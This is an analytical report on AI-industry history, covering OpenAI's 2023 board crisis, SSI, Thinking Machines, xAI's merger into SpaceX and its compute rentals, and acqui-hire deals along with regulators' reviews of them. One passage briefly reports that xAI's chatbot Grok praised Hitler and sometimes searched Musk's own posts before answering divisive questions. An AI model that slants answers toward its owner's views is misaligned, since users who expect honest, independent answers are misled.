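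Accounts of who began the talks differ. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported at the time that the board had approached Dario Amodei, hoping a merger would persuade him to replace Altman. When Sutskever's deposition became public, Toner wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and disputed his memory of the other directors' support, according to Marketing AI Institute. Her denial is compatible with Palazzolo's report, since another director could have made the approach. The report also has the advantage of predating the lawsuit.

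OpenAI's lawyer used Sutskever's deposition to hint that a director with ties to Anthropic had tried to deliver OpenAI to it. She asked him about Toner's past association with the philanthropy that Holden Karnofsky had founded, and about Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. But the board had first appointed Murati, which would be an odd step in such a plan. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a brief summary of the directors' trial testimony, the directors turned to riskier options only after Murati became unwilling to serve and the executives threatened to resign, which sounds like improvisation.

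Sutskever also could not say what Anthropic's practical obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute guesses that they were in both companies' agreements with investors. This is plausible because Amazon and Google had both just promised Anthropic billions and OpenAI depended on Microsoft, so three competing technology companies would have had an interest in the terms. A simpler problem was that OpenAI's staff wanted Altman.

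A merger would have put ChatGPT and Claude in one company under Amodei. If OpenAI's employees had stayed, there would have been one fewer frontier lab, and Google would probably have been the only rival of similar strength. But most of them had threatened to leave. If they had accepted Microsoft's offer, Amodei would have acquired OpenAI's name and models but few of the people who built them, and Altman and Brockman would have been running a new lab inside Microsoft. The number of frontier labs might then have stayed the same, with one more of them inside a large technology company.

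### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple. The company aims only to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, without the distraction of selling products along the way. Meta hired Gross in 2025, and Sutskever became chief executive.

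Investors gave SSI $1 billion within three months, at a valuation of $5 billion. It raised another $2 billion in March 2025, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026). Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* that Alphabet and Nvidia were among its backers by that April, so Google's parent has a stake in this potential rival too.

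SSI's total funding is uncertain. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites the data company PitchBook for a total of more than $7 billion and a valuation of $32 billion. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* puts the total at about $2 billion. The two reported rounds add up to $3 billion, so if PitchBook's figure is right, it must include money that SSI never announced. In July 2026, only 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn. Funding of $7 billion would be over $200 million for each of them, though a company this secretive may well have employees who don't list it there.

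That month Nvidia invested in SSI again. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, put the amount at $5 billion. NVIDIA (2026) said that its new chips would increase SSI's compute tenfold and that it had invested after getting rare access to the lab's secret research. The investment is the closest thing to an outside opinion of SSI's work. But SSI had mainly used Google's chips until then, so Nvidia was also winning a customer from a competitor and would have had reason to invest even if the research had only moderately impressed it.

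SSI has published no notable research. Sutskever says it is studying "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* suggested that a first product was near, but no release had followed by early December. Outsiders cannot tell whether SSI is close to the frontier.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and announced Thinking Machines Lab the following February. Its co-founders included Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Lilian Weng, all formerly of OpenAI. The lab's stated mission is to build AI that "extends human will and judgment", which in practice has meant models that customers can adapt themselves. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes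 this as the largest seed round, or first round of investment, in Silicon Valley's history.

Unlike SSI, Thinking Machines sells products. Its first, Tinker, came out in October 2025 and lets developers fine-tune existing open models (train them further for a particular task). In July 2026 the lab released its own model, Inkling, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives its size as 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. The lab trained it from scratch, which takes much more compute and expertise than adapting someone else's model. Even so, Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) notes that the lab admits Inkling is not the best model available. It is for companies that want to customise a model, and it does not put Thinking Machines among the frontier labs.

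The lab has the means to try again. NVIDIA has invested in it and agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of NVIDIA's newest systems for the lab, enough power for a very large data centre. The lab's valuation is less certain. In late 2025 it was discussing a new round at $50 billion, while The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reports talks at $40 billion or more. Both figures come from negotiations, not a completed funding round.

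In June 2026, Murati gave her first public interview in 18 months, in which she reflected on the firing and argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). OpenAI had an unusually strong check in 2023 because its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Murati helped the board build its case for firing Altman but later helped make the decision impossible to sustain.

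### How far the firing caused the two labs

Sutskever says he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He may well have had one, but he had also accused OpenAI's chief executive and president in writing and lost the dispute, and it is hard to see how he could have stayed chief scientist for long. Altman's firing probably explains why Sutskever left in 2024, but not what he chose to do next. He could have joined Google or Anthropic. Instead he started a company that refuses to sell products until it has built superintelligence, an unusual choice that owes more to his ideas about research than to his dispute with Altman.

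The connection is weaker for Murati, who stayed at OpenAI for ten months after the crisis. She already distrusted Altman before the firing and could have left for that reason even without it. Thinking Machines' plan to make AI customisable also has no obvious relation to the board's complaints.

The available funding made both decisions easier. SSI's first round was about eight times the $124 million that Anthropic's founders raised in 2021, and Thinking Machines' was about sixteen times as large, though neither lab had a product at the time. With that much money available, a famous researcher needs much less of a grievance to leave than Amodei's group did. Sutskever left six months after the firing and Murati left after ten, which suggests that neither left in a rage. I don't think the firing was the sole cause of either lab. I think it made Sutskever's departure very likely and Murati's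 somewhat more likely than it would have been, with investors' money accounting for the rest.

### The return to OpenAI

Thinking Machines began losing its founders within months of raising its $2 billion. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. According to reports the next day, two more researchers were leaving, at least one of them for OpenAI.

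The two companies described Zoph's exit differently. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the technology publication Core Memory. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told her own staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics, and said publicly that the hiring had been in the works for several weeks.

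These accounts are compatible on the sequence of events but differ over why Murati acted. Each company had an interest in its version, because Murati had to reassure employees and investors and Simo had to defend a new hire. Neither company nor Zoph gave Kahn and Goldman an explanation on the record, so there is no good basis for deciding between the accounts.

The others' motives seem more ordinary. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines' staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mainly about money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also mentioned frustration about the lab's unclear product plans, though the lab had since dealt with it. The same person suspected Simo of trying to damage Murati's fundraising. Shares in a young lab are also riskier pay than shares in OpenAI, which was already talking about going public. Limited compute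 may have contributed too.

Weng left in July 2026, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year. She said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI. That move is compatible with her stated reasons, since a research job at a large company may be less taxing than running a start-up.

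Anthropic, by contrast, still had all seven of its controlling founders after almost six years. Much of Murati's team had also worked together before, at OpenAI, so a shared history can't fully explain the difference. Anthropic's founders had more time to build their company before rivals began offering researchers huge sums, and by 2026 their shares were worth far more than most competing offers. Murati's co-founders had to choose between staying for a distant chance of great wealth and leaving for a large, fairly safe sum.

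Thinking Machines kept operating despite the losses and released Inkling six months after Zoph's group left. A lab that raises money on its founders' reputations can evidently survive losing some of them if it has enough other staff and cash. SSI has a tiny staff and no product, so it would find it much harder to replace Sutskever.

The return of Zoph, Metz and Weng to OpenAI also shows that some of the researchers who left had little against the company. They could consider its offer as they would any other job offer. Amodei had refused to work with Brockman and no longer believed Altman, so returning was never a realistic option for him.

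## xAI, from rival lab to a division of SpaceX

In March 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk incorporated a competitor, xAI, and recruited eleven co-founders, most of them from other labs. In less than two years, xAI had one of the best models in the world. A little over a year later, Musk had sold xAI to his rocket company SpaceX, his co-founders had reportedly all left, and Anthropic was renting xAI's first data centre.

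### Why Musk started another lab

In April 2023, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a third option besides OpenAI and Google. He complained that OpenAI was teaching its models to be politically correct, which he considered teaching them to lie. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He compared this to people wanting to protect chimpanzees, which are nonetheless endangered.

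Musk waited until ChatGPT had become a success before starting xAI, which suggests that xAI was a reply to OpenAI. The month he incorporated it, he signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause would have done xAI little harm, since it had no model yet, and would have given it time to catch up. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, the form Musk had chosen for OpenAI in 2017. Nevada records show that it gave up this status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

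Musk's fears about AI may still have been sincere. He had worried about who would control AGI since before OpenAI existed, and his argument for a third option resembles the argument Altman made to him in 2015. The two readings also overlap, because Musk's stated reasons for founding xAI were largely complaints about OpenAI.

xAI has a poor record on truth-seeking. In the summer of 2025 it had to change its chatbot, Grok, after Grok began praising Hitler, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *X-odus*. That July, users also noticed that the newest version sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on divisive subjects.

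### Colossus and the first strong models

xAI caught up quickly mainly because Musk could get money and chips faster than other founders. The company raised about $12 billion in 2024, roughly a hundred times what Anthropic's founders had started with. Musk also drew on his other companies. In 2024 he had Nvidia send X and xAI thousands of chips that it had reserved for Tesla, and said that Tesla had nowhere to install them.

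Many of xAI's chips went to Colossus, a data centre in a disused appliance factory in Memphis. Musk's companies built it in 122 days, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a New York Times report and company filings. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said a project like this would normally take about four years, though he was praising a very large customer. The companies saved time by starting with an existing building and by generating power on site with gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Local residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution. Colossus opened with 100,000 chips, and xAI doubled that number in about three months.

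xAI trained Grok 3 there and released it in February 2025. The model went to the top of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models, but Google took the lead the next month. Grok 4 followed in July and scored about 16% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, the best result of any public model at the time.

These results fit what Sutskever told Musk in 2017, that nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly. But a large data centre probably would not have been enough without the work that others had already done. xAI's co-founders had learned their methods at other labs, and Musk later conceded in court that xAI had partly trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models.

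### The merger with X

xAI's first merger was with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. Musk owned both companies, and xAI paid entirely in its own shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting $12 billion of debt. xAI got a stream of posts to train on and a large audience for Grok. X's investors, whose company had lost value since Musk bought it in 2022, got shares in a business that was growing much faster.

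Musk said that the futures of xAI and X were "intertwined". Their finances were also linked, because xAI now had to carry X's debt as well as pay for its own data centres.

### The sale to SpaceX

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI. It paid 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company. Investors had valued xAI at $230 billion a month earlier. Employees could sell their shares back for cash.

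*Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) gives $526.59 as the value of an xAI share, while The Decoder gives almost the same figure for a SpaceX share. If the exchange ratio is correct, The Decoder must be right, and an xAI share was worth about $75.

Musk's official reason was that power plants on Earth could not meet AI's electricity needs and that within two or three years the cheapest place to run AI would be in orbit, on solar-powered satellites. SpaceX planned to launch up to a million of them. Nobody had shown that this would work, and Musk did not mention Grok in his announcement. In November SpaceX said it would spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas, so it evidently did not expect satellites to replace them soon.

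xAI's need for cash is a better explanation for the timing. Bloomberg reported that the company was burning through about $1 billion a month, and the prospectus that SpaceX filed before its listing suggests that the true cost was soon much higher. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX also put $7.72 billion into AI equipment and buildings that quarter. The loss and the investment together come to about $10 billion in three months, though some of the loss is depreciation, which uses no cash. xAI had raised $20 billion in January, and at that rate it would have lasted about half a year.

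SpaceX could not have paid these bills for long out of its own earnings. Its best business, the satellite internet service Starlink, had an operating income of $4.42 billion in 2025, less than the AI business lost, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter. But SpaceX was much easier to sell to the public than xAI, which had little revenue apart from X. SpaceX listed in June and raised $75 billion.

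The merger's benefit to Tesla's shareholders was less clear than its benefit to xAI. Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI's January funding round and within weeks held a stake in a SpaceX subsidiary. It had also sold xAI $430 million of batteries in 2025. Musk's companies could support one another this way because he ran them all, but each company's outside investors had different interests.

### The co-founders leave

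Tony Wu, who led xAI's work on reasoning, announced on 9 February, about a week after the sale, that he was leaving. Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced his departure the next day. The founding team had twelve members including Musk, and six of them had now quit. According to Nolan, the other four were Kyle Kosic, who went to OpenAI in 2024; Christian Szegedy, who left in February 2025; Igor Babuschkin, who left that August to start a venture capital firm; and Greg Yang, who left in January 2026 because of his health. The five remaining co-founders other than Musk had reportedly left by the end of March.

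Their reasons are mostly unclear. Nolan cites reports of tension over technical demands and the pace of product development, and the Financial Times reported that Musk was frustrated with the poor results of xAI's "companions", chatbots with invented personalities. Ba thanked Musk and said he would stay close to the team, as people leaving a powerful employer tend to do. The sale also made it a convenient time to leave, because people's shares were now worth a great deal and they could sell them.

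No single quarrel seems to explain the co-founders' departures, and nothing suggests that they left together over a principle, as Amodei's group did. xAI's general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering had also left within a year. Departures from so many different roles suggest that the company was a hard place to work, or that few of its leaders felt it was theirs.

In May 2026 Musk ended xAI as a separate company and made it part of SpaceX. It had lasted a little over three years.

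### The agreement with Anthropic

That month Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Memphis site, now called Colossus 1, and soon expanded into Colossus 2. Under the original terms, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in May and June while SpaceX brought the machines into service. Either side could cancel with 90 days' notice.

The two companies have since enlarged the deal several times. IT之家, citing Anthropic's prospectus, puts the agreements they signed and amended between May and October at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which the companies expected in December. That would be over $9 billion a quarter, compared with the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026.

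Some reports, including *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026), say Anthropic already paid the $3.1 billion in November. It could not have been paying that much a month in the summer, because SpaceX's whole AI business took in only $2.5 billion a month in the third quarter.

The agreement runs until 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice once the periods that bar cancellation end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could then lose much of its compute within three months if Musk changed his mind, and he had publicly insulted the company as recently as February. However, he would lose his largest tenant, which gives him a strong reason to keep the agreement.

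Google, the other big tenant, agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk says it wants more (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*). That is roughly $8,400 a month per chip. The $920 million figure comes from SpaceX's filings, while The New York Times reported about $800 million.

### Rent and rank by December 2026

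Renting out compute has quickly changed SpaceX's accounts. Its AI division's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third, overtaking Starlink's. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports an operating profit of $2.79 billion for SpaceX as a whole. The AI division is still spending far more than it earns, with capital expenditure of $16.44 billion that quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

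Grok also improved during 2026. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a popular tool for programmers, and in July released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor's help (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.6 followed in August. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) reports a score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. That score tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was one point below Anthropic's Fable 5, though SpaceXAI chose which comparisons to publish.

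The newest model, Grok 4.7, came out in September. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that it easily beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design. SpaceX ran these tests itself. The results put Grok close to the frontier, probably fourth among the Western labs, where Musk had also ranked xAI at the trial in the spring.

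In private, Musk told staff that the company was falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI, The New York Times reported on 23 November. He said it therefore earned more by renting out its GPUs, the chips that train and run models, than by using them all for Grok. In August he briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He made some of them justify their chip use every week and warned that he might fire anyone who wasted chips. He wrote that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks".

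Some of this was surely meant to frighten engineers into working harder, so it may exaggerate how far behind they were. But Musk also acted on it in September, when he closed the companions project and moved engineers from Digital Optimus, a project to build AI office workers, to Grok's core abilities. He also disbanded the team behind Grok's image generator, according to Kitson's *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (2026).

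### Whether it still competes

SpaceX's AI division is no longer an independent company, but it still trains its own models, owns its data centres and answers to someone who runs none of the other labs. It rents chips to competitors while still competing with them, as Google does with Anthropic.

But SpaceX depends on its tenants much more than Google, which has other profits and billions of users for its models. Once Anthropic's capacity is complete, the two big contracts should bring in about $4 billion a month, while the whole division averaged about $2.5 billion a month in the third quarter. Musk gives up rent on every chip he keeps for Grok, which is harder to justify while Grok trails the best models. The tenants use the chips to improve models that compete with Grok. Musk could still end the contracts and use all the capacity for training, but he would need another way to pay for the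 data centres. For now the division is a real competitor, but Musk makes more money when its rivals do well.

### What the rivalry could and could not do

Rivalry with OpenAI gave Musk a good reason to start xAI, and his wealth made it a strong lab within two years, but the rivalry was less useful for keeping people. Anthropic's founders shared a grievance against OpenAI's leaders and had each helped decide to leave. xAI's co-founders had joined Musk in a dispute that was mostly his, so they had less reason to stay when the work became unpleasant or another offer looked better. They also had less power, because Musk controlled the company and could merge it with his other companies.

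xAI might well have failed as an ordinary start-up. Few outside investors would have kept paying $10 billion a quarter for the fourth-best model. Musk could move the lab into SpaceX and raise money from people who also wanted rockets and satellites. The quarrel with OpenAI therefore explains why xAI began, but Musk's other companies explain much better why it survived.

Musk's rivalry with OpenAI continues. On 18 November he said that SpaceX's forecasts assume no sales of compute to OpenAI. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says* (2026) reports that he connected this to doubts about how fast OpenAI's needs would grow, a reason that is commercial but also rather hostile. Renting to Anthropic and Google also strengthens OpenAI's main competitors, so Colossus may be hurting OpenAI more by running their models than it did by running Grok.

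But there is little sign that Musk chooses his customers for that purpose. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that he was reluctant to rent out chips at first, but that by the summer his staff were discussing a lease with Microsoft. That spring, Musk had accused Microsoft in court of helping OpenAI betray him.

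## Deals that buy the people and leave the company

SpaceX could buy all of xAI because Musk ran both companies. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta have mostly used hire-and-license deals with start-ups they did not control, hiring staff and licensing technology, though Meta once bought a minority stake instead of a licence.

### How the deal works

Microsoft set the pattern for these deals in March 2024 with Inflection. After leaving Google, Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company two years earlier with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board. Inflection trained its own models and offered a chatbot, Pi, as a friendly companion.

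The best description of the deal is the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft offered jobs to almost all of Inflection's staff. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* says that 70 employees went with the founders.

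Microsoft also paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to use the technology and license it to others. Without a licence, the people Microsoft hired could not safely have used the code and models they had built, which Inflection still owned. Microsoft paid another $30 million for Inflection and its shareholders to give up any right to sue over the hiring. It also enlarged a line of credit it had already given Inflection, and promised that some of the engineers it had hired would help Inflection for a while.

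The licence fee also worked as a purchase price. American Action Forum reports that Inflection used it to pay off investors. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, so the $620 million fee alone cannot have repaid everyone in full, but Microsoft was one of those investors and Inflection may have had cash left. The technology itself was probably not worth $620 million to Microsoft, which could already use OpenAI's models. Microsoft told the CMA that it did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

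Such a deal benefits some employees more than others. Those who move get new contracts from a rich company, while those who stay own shares in a business that has just lost its leaders. The remaining employees' part of the fee depends on how much the board distributes and how many of their shares have vested, or become fully theirs.

The start-up survives with a new chief executive and a narrower business. Inflection turned to selling AI to companies, and in August 2024 it announced a cap on how much people could use Pi.

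The structure matters because of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the American law on reporting mergers. Companies must report large purchases of voting shares or assets and then wait, usually for thirty days, while the authorities decide whether to investigate. Hiring people is not a purchase of assets, and the authorities have generally treated a licence as one only if it is exclusive. A buyer that hires the staff and takes a non-exclusive licence can therefore finish within days. This speed may be very valuable even if the authorities would have approved a full purchase, since a competitor can hire the same researchers during a long review.

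Apart from any wish to avoid review, a buyer may want forty researchers but have no use for the other two hundred employees, the office lease or the lawsuits. Microsoft told the CMA that buying all of Inflection would have brought no material benefits. This is plausible, but it was also in Microsoft's interest to tell a competition authority that.

### Five deals in sixteen months

By July 2025, four similar deals had followed. Most of the prices come from press reports. Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) collected several of these reports in a letter to the American antitrust agencies.

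| Buyer and start-up | Date | Reported payment | Who moved | The start-up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Suleyman, Simonyan and about 70 others | Sells AI to businesses |
| Amazon, Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | The founders and about two-thirds of the staff | Continued with a small team and its existing models |
| Google, Character.AI | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 others | Kept its chatbot service but relied more on outside models |
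| Meta, Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% of the company | Alexandr Wang and a few others | Lost major customers and cut staff |
| Google, Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 others | Cognition bought what was left |

Microsoft paid about $9 million for each person who moved from Inflection. Google paid about $60 million per person at Windsurf and roughly $85 million at Character.AI, compared with nearly $15 million when it won Geoffrey Hinton and his two students in 2012. These averages are crude because the payments also covered licences and investor buyouts, and a buyer may want two or three people far more than the rest. But they give some idea of how much more expensive AI teams had become.

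Adept, founded in 2022, was building software that could operate other programs on a user's behalf. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion. Adept said it made the Amazon deal because its original plan, to build both general AI models and a product for businesses, would have required too much attention to fundraising. Amazon put Adept's chief executive, David Luan, in charge of a new San Francisco lab, which released a similar agent, Nova Act, in 2025.

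Adept co-founder Ashish Vaswani had already left to start Essential AI. In June 2026 Nvidia hired its team too, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, which calls the deal part of an expected consolidation of start-ups.

OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, for about $3 billion. The deal fell through, reportedly in part because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. The same day, Google announced a $2.4 billion deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence to the technology and brought over Windsurf's chief executive, his co-founder and the research team to work on Gemini. About 250 people remained at Windsurf, many of them unsure whether they would get any of the money.

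Three days later Cognition, a rival maker of coding software, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand and customers. OpenAI had wanted both this business and the researchers, who went to Google. Cognition promised that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds, which suggests that some would otherwise have missed out. Within weeks it laid off about 30 of them and offered the others money to leave.

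Scale's deal differs most from the Inflection pattern because Meta bought shares instead of a licence. The stake was just under half of the company and carried no votes, so Meta did not formally take control. Scale paid most of the money to its shareholders, including employees with vested shares.

But Scale's business was preparing and labelling training data for AI labs, and its customers included Meta's competitors. Within days, Google, its largest customer, was planning to leave, because staying would have meant revealing what it was working on to a supplier partly owned by Meta. Other customers left too. Weeks later, Scale cut 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors. Warren and colleagues report that one investor compared the company to a "gutted fish". Meta had just bought almost half of Scale at a valuation of about $29 billion, and the deal damaged the company. Meta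 probably expected this, so it is hard to believe that it mainly wanted the stake.

### Noam Shazeer leaves Google twice

Shazeer joined Google in 2000. In 2017 he and seven others wrote "Attention Is All You Need," which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. He and his colleague Daniel De Freitas later built a chatbot that Google would not release to the public. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, where users could talk to invented characters or imitations of famous people.

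Character.AI had millions of users but needed a lot of compute to serve them and to train its own models, and it had raised only about $190 million. In August 2024 Google paid for a licence, and Shazeer returned to Google with De Freitas and part of the research team. The money bought out investors at a valuation of $2.5 billion, two and a half times the previous year's. Shazeer, who owned a large share, reportedly made several hundred million dollars. Google made him one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

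In June 2026, twenty-two months later, he left for OpenAI.

If Google mainly wanted Shazeer, it paid more than $120 million for each month he worked there. During that time, Gemini went from trailing OpenAI's models to leading several rankings. Nobody outside Google can tell how much he contributed, since many hundreds of people worked on the same models. But even a small contribution could have been worth billions to a company of Google's size, and no competitor had him for almost two years.

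In 2014, Google had instead made part of the payment to DeepMind's founders depend on their staying for years. The terms of Shazeer's return are not public, but they either ran out or were worth less to him than the move. Axios says OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public, with more room to rise than Google's. Shazeer was already very rich, so money may not have been decisive.

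Parents sued Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers who had used its chatbots, and in late 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. The families also sued Google, even though avoiding a start-up's legal troubles is supposed to be one advantage of not buying it. A judge let the claims against Google go forward, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

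### Meta, the lab that buying built

Meta has relied on purchases and expensive hiring more than any other frontier lab. Facebook first tried to buy DeepMind, but the founders accepted a lower bid. In December 2013, Mark Zuckerberg recruited Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of deep learning. Facebook let him stay in New York and keep his university post, and his lab published most of its work. Hiring LeCun cost far less than buying DeepMind would have, but it gave Facebook a respected research group rather than a company with a single goal.

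By 2023 Meta was a leading developer of language models, which it released as Llama for anyone to download. Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. Zuckerberg responded that June by buying the Scale stake and putting Wang, who was 28 and had run a data business, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

He then tried to buy some of the labs founded by people who had left OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever refused to sell Safe Superintelligence, so Meta hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Mira Murati refused to sell Thinking Machines, so Meta approached her staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that one of her co-founders, Andrew Tulloch, turned down a package that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, a description Meta called inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta in October anyway. Meta hired both founders without a licence from, or a stake in, either company.

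These sums look less reckless beside Meta's other spending. Its capital expenditure in 2025 was about $72 billion, mostly on data centres and the machines in them, and the Scale deal cost about a fifth of that. The deal would pay for itself if a better team could make that investment somewhat more productive.

The new arrangement made LeCun's position awkward. He had argued for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, and Meta was now spending more on them than ever. He also had to report to Wang, who was less than half his age. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some in the lab LeCun had founded. He announced his departure the next month. In a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times, he called Wang inexperienced and said that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do.

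LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), works on "world models", systems that learn from video and other sensor data how physical surroundings behave. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun's dispute with Meta was partly about rank, but his scientific objection predated Wang's appointment, and he had stated it publicly many times. He would probably have struggled to pursue his programme at Meta under any manager who believed in language models. AMI Labs is not yet a frontier lab in the sense of training leading general-purpose models, and LeCun does not want to compete on those terms.

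Tulloch left Meta in September 2026, after about eleven months.

Meta's money mainly bought a quick restart. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, ten months after the Scale deal. It was far better than Llama 4 but still behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta might have recovered without Wang, because it already had the compute and could have promoted someone internally. The spending did not produce a stable team, and Meta lost the scientist it had hired after failing to acquire DeepMind.

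### What the authorities decided

Only the Inflection deal has had a full public examination. Three European authorities agreed that it amounted to a merger, but none of them blocked it.

The CMA decided in September 2024 that a team with relevant know-how could count as an enterprise under British merger law, even without other assets. It reasoned that models go out of date so quickly that the people who develop them are the core of the business. To review the deal, it also had to show that Microsoft and Inflection together supplied at least 25% of the British chatbot market. It did so by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it believed Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, added between zero and five percentage points to the combined share.

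The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi was about as capable as many other chatbots but had failed to keep gaining users, and rivals could easily copy its main attraction, its emotional tone. No potential business customer who had looked at Inflection's models saw anything that made them more attractive than established alternatives.

The European Commission (2024) concluded that Microsoft had taken everything necessary to acquire Inflection's position in the markets for AI models and chatbots, but Inflection's sales were too small for the EU's ordinary merger rules to apply. The Commission invited member states to refer the case to it, and seven did. On 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that a country cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their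 requests. The Dutch authority, ACM, explained that it did not yet have the power to examine deals below its national thresholds.

Germany came closer to having jurisdiction over Microsoft's deal with Inflection. It can review a deal worth more than €400 million even if the start-up has low sales, and Microsoft had paid more than that. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) called the arrangement a de facto takeover. However, the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users.

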